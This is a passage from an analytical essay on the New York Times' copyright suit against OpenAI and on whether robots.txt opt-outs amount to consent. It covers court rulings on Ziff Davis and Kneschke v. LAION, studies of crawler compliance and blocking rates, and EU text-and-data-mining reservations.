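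In his April 4 *Opinion* (2025) for the Southern District of New York, Stein refused to dismiss the older claims. On a motion to dismiss, he had to assume that the facts in the complaint were true, and OpenAI could still try to prove that the Times knew earlier. JD Supra's *The New York Times Calls Out OpenAI on Its Motion to Dismiss* had said that discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, might settle the matter. OpenAI did not seek summary judgment on the time limit in its September 2026 brief against the news publishers. The August 2023 measures do not help OpenAI on this point, because they show only that the Times knew four months before it sued.

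### Ziff Davis and the force of robots.txt

Ziff Davis, which owns CNET, Mashable and PCMag, tested whether ignoring robots.txt is itself unlawful. It sued OpenAI in April 2025, alleging that GPTBot had copied its sites even though their robots.txt files disallowed it. Besides copyright infringement, it claimed a violation of section 1201(a), which prohibits circumventing "a technological measure that effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. Under the statute, a measure effectively controls access if people ordinarily need to apply information (such as a password), a process or a treatment, with the owner's authority, to get in.

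Stein dismissed the claim on December 15, 2025. He compared robots.txt to a sign asking visitors to "keep off the grass", which does not control access to a lawn. A crawler can fetch a page without doing anything to get past the file, so the file did not meet the statutory definition. Stein also held that OpenAI had not circumvented anything, because disregarding a request is different from decrypting a work or breaking into a computer. He distinguished a 2007 case, *Healthcare Advocates v. Harding*, in which a robots.txt file had prevented users of the Wayback Machine from seeing archived pages.

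Ziff Davis then tried to add stronger allegations that OpenAI employees had found that obeying robots.txt hindered their work, and that the company had reconfigured GPTBot to bypass the files. Stein (2025), in a second *Opinion & Order* three days after the first, refused to allow the amendment because it would not have changed the result. Even if the new allegations were true, robots.txt would still stop a crawler only if its operator chose to obey it. He therefore did not need to consider whether reconfiguring GPTBot would have amounted to circumvention.

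Under Stein's reasoning, GPTBot could have ignored the Times's August 2023 block without violating section 1201(a). A publisher that wants section 1201(a)'s protection needs a barrier that works without the crawler's cooperation, such as a login. The ruling does not affect claims for ordinary infringement, and Ziff Davis's claims over training went ahead. The ruling also does not settle whether ignoring robots.txt could support a claim for trespass or under the federal computer-crime statute, as the law professor Eric Goldman points out in *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?* Goldman expects scrapers to cite the ruling in those cases anyway.

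OpenAI (2025) argued against Ziff Davis that robots.txt does not control access, and it now argues against the Times that leaving a crawler out of the file amounts to consent. These positions can both be correct, since the file can express a publisher's wishes without enforcing them. But if OpenAI treats a crawler's absence from the file as permission, it cannot easily treat an express "Disallow" as irrelevant to what it knew.

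The Times relies more on blocking in its lawsuit against Perplexity, an AI search company. In that suit, filed in December 2025, the Times alleges that Perplexity kept taking its articles by evading its blocks. It makes no comparable allegation about GPTBot in its complaint against OpenAI. If the Times proves the evasion, Perplexity would struggle to claim an implied licence or to deny that it knew of the objection. Stein's comparison with a sign on a lawn would also be harder to apply to a disguised crawler that gets past a hard block, because such a block makes the server refuse requests that it recognises.

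### The motions before the court

The news publishers filed their own motion for summary judgment on the same day as OpenAI's. According to PPC Land, they argue that Common Crawl's terms require people who use its archive to observe the terms of the sites it came from. This argument does not depend on the August 2023 changes. The requirement does not give the Times a contract with a developer who only downloads the archive, but it supports the argument that OpenAI had reason to check what publishers allowed.

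The publishers also describe how OpenAI obtained the New York Times Annotated Corpus, which contains more than 1.8 million articles published between 1987 and 2007. OpenAI got it from the Linguistic Data Consortium, which distributes text for language research, so blocking crawlers could not have prevented this. The user licence allowed only non-commercial linguistic education, research and technology development. These limits are easier to prove than terms linked from a web page because they came with the dataset. OpenAI might argue that its early research complied with them, but that would be difficult to argue for a model it sells.

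The US government supports OpenAI on fair use. It told the court that restricting language models through a mistaken reading of the doctrine would hold back scientific progress and harm American prosperity (United States, 2026). In October the publishers opposed OpenAI's and Microsoft's motions, arguing that the companies want to be free to copy entire articles, according to Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments*. As of late November 2026, OpenAI's page on the lawsuit listed no ruling on fair use.

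Stein could treat training and retrieval differently. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, asked to file a brief supporting neither side. The foundation thinks training is probably fair use, but does not think the same of ChatGPT's practice of fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers. If Stein agreed, the GPTBot block would have little bearing on OpenAI's liability, but the Times's delay in blocking ChatGPT-User could determine whether OpenAI had permission for some of the copies Browse made.

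## Whether an opt-out amounts to consent

An opt-out lets a company use an article until its owner objects, while an opt-in requires the owner's agreement first. The Times used OpenAI's opt-out in August 2023 while maintaining that OpenAI needed its agreement anyway. Whether an owner who never objected has consented depends on the law and on what the owner knew, what it could refuse, and what it stood to lose by refusing.

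### The opt-out as a courtesy

OpenAI regards training on public web pages as fair use and says it offers an opt-out because that is the right thing to do, not because the law requires it. On this view, training doesn't need a site owner's consent, so an owner who lets GPTBot in has not agreed to anything, and one who blocks it gets more than the law requires. There is also a practical argument for the opt-out, since no developer could negotiate with the owners of millions of sites, but any owner can add two lines to a text file.

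That control is useful only if crawlers obey it. Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, tested this on a busy website at Duke University. They started with the site's normal robots.txt file and made it stricter every two weeks. They first asked crawlers to wait 30 seconds between pages, then closed everything except one directory, and finally closed the whole site to all but eight exempt crawlers. Under the full ban, GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot followed the rule in 100 percent of their requests. Bytespider, run by TikTok's owner ByteDance, which does not promise that the crawler will obey, followed it in 3 percent.

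The average compliance score fell from 62 percent for the delay rule to 26 percent for the full ban, and Kim and colleagues conclude that crawlers are less likely to obey stricter rules. Part of that drop may come from the study's design, since several crawlers were already waiting 30 seconds between pages before the delay rule was in place. GPTBot scored only about 30 percent on the one-directory rule, but it scored highest on the full ban, which is the rule a publisher uses to shut it out completely.

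The evidence on ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages while answering a user, is mixed. It also scored 100 percent under Duke's full ban. But in March 2025, Cui, Zha and colleagues closed one directory of their own server to it and asked ChatGPT to summarise a page there, a test they report in *The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance*. Their log shows that ChatGPT-User fetched robots.txt and then, within the same second, the forbidden page. This was a single test, but OpenAI had said ChatGPT-User would honour the file.

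Timing is a bigger problem for OpenAI's position than crawlers disobeying an opt-out. OpenAI had already released GPT-4 when it published GPTBot's name, and blocking a crawler doesn't remove what a model has already learned. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) makes the general objection that opting out is ineffective once a developer has trained on a work, and that no owner can opt out every copy of a work on the web.

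Cui and colleagues looked for traces of such earlier copying. They took 1,796 sentences published before May 10, 2023, on sites that later barred the main AI crawlers, and asked models to produce each sentence given the one before it. GPT-4o-mini closely matched 65 of them. The count is uncertain because the prompts included words from the missing sentence, which makes a close match easier. The researchers treat the matches as possible violations of robots.txt, but every sentence was published before OpenAI announced GPTBot, so the company could have collected them all without breaking a rule that named its crawler.

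A defender of the opt-out can reply that developers replace their models, so a block set in 2023 protects new articles from later training. This is fair for articles published after the block, at least where GPTBot is OpenAI's only way to get them. The block does little for the Times's back catalogue, which OpenAI already had.

Publishers that opt out may also lose readers. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (Zhao and Berman, 2026) compared newspapers that blocked AI crawlers with those that had not yet blocked them or never did. The main sample has 30 newspaper sites, 24 of which eventually blocked the crawlers. Weekly visits fell by about 7 percent within six weeks of a block. A panel that records only human browsing gave a similar estimate, but its margin of error runs from a 15 percent loss to a 2 percent gain. The effect was concentrated in the largest publishers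 and was no longer statistically significant after about 20 weeks.

Zhao and Berman suggest that chatbots mention blocked publishers less often, so fewer people think of visiting them. This explanation fits poorly with a block on a training crawler, which cannot change an existing model's output six weeks later. Blocking crawlers that fetch pages for live answers could have such an effect. If blocking does reduce visits, some publishers may leave crawlers unblocked because they fear losing readers, so their failure to opt out is weak evidence that they agree to training.

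### Permission first

Roy Kaufman is an executive at the Copyright Clearance Center, which sells collective licences on behalf of publishers. In The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, he argues that copying needs the owner's consent unless an exception applies, so owners did not need to say anything. Most publishers did not know that AI companies might train on their pages. Their silence about AI, he writes, "should not be interpreted as permission to copy materials".

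Publishers' behavior supports him, since they tended to refuse sooner when a company told them which crawler to block. The Times blocked GPTBot soon after OpenAI announced it. In a sample of several hundred popular sites, Cui and colleagues found that those which listed GPTBot took a median of 27 days to do so. The median was 209 days for anthropic-ai, a crawler name that nobody had officially documented.

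Common Crawl is a harder case for Kaufman, because its crawler, CCBot, had a public name long before 2023. In the same sample, only five sites listed CCBot at the start of that year, and 156 more added it later. The lack of a name cannot explain that delay. A better explanation is that few publishers thought of a nonprofit archive as a supplier to commercial AI, although OpenAI had disclosed in 2020 that it used the archive for GPT-3.

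Default settings are another reason to be careful about treating silence as consent. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, checked 3.4 million reachable sites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany in October 2026. The share that opted out of AI training ranged from 0.70 percent in Germany to 3.82 percent in the Czech Republic, and many of the sites that opted out had not made the choice themselves. IdoSell, a Polish platform for online shops, blocks AI crawlers unless the merchant changes a setting, and 95.2 percent of its shops carry the block. Squarespace, which hosts websites, leaves the equivalent setting off by default, and 0.19 percent of its live sites use it.

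Merchants on one platform may well differ from site owners on the other, but they are unlikely to differ by that much. Most owners seem to keep the setting they are given, so neither an open robots.txt file nor a block written by the platform is good evidence of whether they consent. The Times is different because it changed its own file.

Kaufman concedes the argument's main weakness, which is that an exception such as fair use applies whether or not the owner consents, so reserving rights "will not help if it is fair use". A reader of his article also objected that search engines copy pages without asking, and site owners welcome it. The reply in another comment was that search engines send readers back to the site, while AI training brings most creators no traffic or credit and may compete with them. That is a good reason to treat the two uses differently, but it concerns who benefits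 rather than whether the owner consented.

The Times's agreement with Amazon is an example of opt-in. In May 2025 the newspaper announced a multi-year licence, its first for generative AI. Amazon may train its own models on material from the Times, its cooking site and its sports publication, The Athletic, and may show summaries and short excerpts in products such as the Alexa assistant. The Wall Street Journal later reported that Amazon pays $20 million to $25 million a year. The deal shows that the Times objects only to unpaid and unapproved training.

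A licence can specify the products, the period and the price, which a robots.txt file cannot. *terms.txt* (2026) describes the file as "a preference signal being asked to do the work of a licensing system". But opt-in does not solve the problem of removal either. When Amazon's licence ends, models trained under it will still contain what they learned, unless the contract requires Amazon to retire them.

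### The cost to researchers, archives and small developers

Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) argue in *Consent in Crisis* that a site which blocks Common Crawl or the Internet Archive to stop AI companies also blocks everyone else who uses those collections. More than 10,000 research articles reportedly cite Common Crawl. The paper, written for the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who audit training data, takes no position on whether a site's earlier silence implied consent.

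"Consent in Crisis", a 2024 paper, examined 14,000 web domains behind three public training sets, using archived copies of each site's robots.txt file and terms. Between April 2023 and April 2024, the share of text from sites that completely barred at least one major AI or archive crawler rose from about 1 percent to between 5 and 7 percent. Among the largest sources, it rose from under 3 percent to between 20 and 33 percent.

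These figures overstate the loss for any single developer, because they count a site as restricted even if it barred only OpenAI. In the largest sources of one training set, sites with 25.9 percent of the text barred OpenAI, but sites with only 4.9 percent barred Cohere, a smaller AI company, and sites with 3.2 percent barred the Internet Archive. Small developers with their own crawlers were therefore barred from less text than OpenAI. Small developers that depended on Common Crawl were more restricted than those with their own crawlers, because sites with 13.3 percent of the text barred Common Crawl.

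Blocking has become much more common since then, especially among reputable news sites. In *Is Misinformation More Open?*, Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025) used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which grades news outlets, to select 3,369 reputable news sites and 710 misinformation sites. Of the sites with a working robots.txt file, 60.0 percent of the reputable ones completely blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1 percent of the misinformation sites. The figure for reputable sites was 23 percent in September 2023.

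A developer who obeys robots.txt may therefore find false news easier to collect than accurate news. The study does not measure what ends up in a model, and developers can filter out bad sources or pay for good ones. But filtering does not replace the missing journalism, and large companies can pay for it most easily.

Kaufman answers that nothing is disappearing, because owners are asking for consent and licences are on sale. He says that small AI firms buy them, usually for less than large firms pay, and that collective licences help small publishers reach buyers they would struggle to reach alone. He also points to a 2017 commitment by leading science publishers to let researchers at subscribing institutions mine their journals for non-commercial work at no extra cost. Kaufman has an interest in this answer because his employer sells such licences, but it is a good answer where a collective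 licence exists.

His answer falls short in the Times's case. A university lab cannot pay what Amazon reportedly pays, and the 2017 commitment covers subscribed journals, not newspapers. The Times blocks CCBot and the Internet Archive's crawler with no exception for scholars, and robots.txt provides no way to write one. The Times could still give researchers access by agreement, but it would then decide who may study it, which is a particular problem for research on the newspaper itself.

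### Terms and crawler rules that disagree

A developer who wants to respect owners' wishes must also work out what those wishes are. Longpre and colleagues found that terms of service and robots.txt files often contradict each other. Of the text from the largest sites in one training set, 35.1 percent came from sites with terms against crawling but no robots.txt file, and 20.3 percent came from sites with a restrictive robots.txt file but no terms. Some owners who tried to block Anthropic used the wrong name; 4.5 percent of sites barred crawler names that Anthropic does not recognise but left out ClaudeBot.

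Cui and colleagues later found 98 sites whose policies expressly ban AI training. Only 43 of them completely blocked GPTBot, 18 gave every AI crawler in the study full access, and none blocked all 13 crawlers associated with training. Pages from such sites had reached FineWeb, a public training set built from Common Crawl. FineWeb contained 197,151 pages from 75 of the 108 sites the researchers checked.

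The Times refuses AI training in both its terms of service and its robots.txt file, and it has worked to make the two consistent. According to Cui and colleagues, the robots.txt file listed 42 crawlers by April 2025. Since February 23, 2024, the file has also included a statement restricting the use of Times content for data mining and AI development. A publisher that uses only one kind of refusal needs to know which kind counts, and in the European Union that is a legal question.

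### Reserving rights in the European Union

Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive allows anyone, including companies, to copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access to them. Copyright owners can opt out by expressly reserving their rights "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means" for online content. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to identify and respect these reservations. Kaufman accepts that EU law treats silence as permission under this exception, but rejects that idea elsewhere.

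A machine-readable reservation is one that software can detect and act on without a person reading the page. By most accounts, a robots.txt rule qualifies, and so does the TDM Reservation Protocol, which records the owner's choice in a file, a page's code or the server's reply. It is less clear whether an ordinary sentence in a site's terms qualifies, since a program can copy the sentence without recognizing it as a reservation.

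The leading German case is *Kneschke v. LAION*. LAION, a nonprofit in Hamburg, built a free dataset of 5.85 billion image-caption pairs. To check a caption against its picture, it downloaded a photograph by Robert Kneschke from a stock photo agency's website. The agency's terms prohibited the use of "automated programs" to scrape or download, according to Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)*. Kneschke argued that this prohibition reserved the rights to the photograph.

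He lost twice, as Technology's Legal Edge (2025) reports, but the two courts took different views of the sentence:

- On September 27, 2024, the Regional Court of Hamburg dismissed his claim. It remarked that a reservation in ordinary language may be machine-readable, though it did not need the point to decide the case.
- On December 10, 2025, the Higher Regional Court dismissed his appeal. It held that the plain-language reservation was not sufficient, according to heise online's *AI Training*.

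The appeal ruling leaves open whether ordinary language may suffice in future. Lawenda notes that the court called the general question disputed and the requirement open to any technology, so better software might change the answer. HLC's *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)* explains that, as a separate ground for its decision, the court let LAION rely on the exception for scientific research, which comes from Article 3 of the directive and which owners cannot opt out of. EU law therefore partly answers the objection about researchers by letting them mine works that companies may not.

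Kneschke has taken the case to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which heard it on September 3, 2026. Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) gives December 17 as the date of the decision. The EU's Court of Justice is considering similar questions in *Like Company v. Google*, a Hungarian publisher's case about the chatbot Gemini. On November 3, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised the court that Article 4 usually covers training and that robots.txt is a valid way to object. According to KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026), Szpunar thinks terms of service could also suffice if current crawlers reliably understand them. The judges often follow such opinions but do not have to.

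A Munich court read the exception more narrowly in November 2025, when it ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by the German music rights society GEMA. It held that the exception covers copying to compile training data but not copying during training. The official summary at Gesetze Bayern lists the case as under appeal. If the court's reading prevails, an owner's silence would permit a company to build a dataset but not to train a model on it.

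The American court hearing the Times's lawsuit will not apply Article 4, but the European cases are a useful comparison. The Times's 2019 scraping clause, with its "robots, spiders, scripts", closely resembles the agency's sentence about automated programs. Under the Hamburg appeal ruling, the clause would probably have failed as a reservation when OpenAI was collecting text for its early models. The August 2023 GPTBot rule would very likely count as one, though only for later copying and perhaps only against GPTBot. Lawenda cites a 2024 case in which an Amsterdam court found a robots.txt file insufficient because it excluded only certain AI crawlers.

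The statement that the Times added to its robots.txt file in 2024 might fill that gap, since it is not limited to the crawlers named in the file. It is still written in ordinary language, but it is in the one file that every compliant crawler fetches. Under Szpunar's test, its validity would depend on whether crawlers can reliably interpret it. A language model could do so easily, but a conventional crawler processes only the standard commands.
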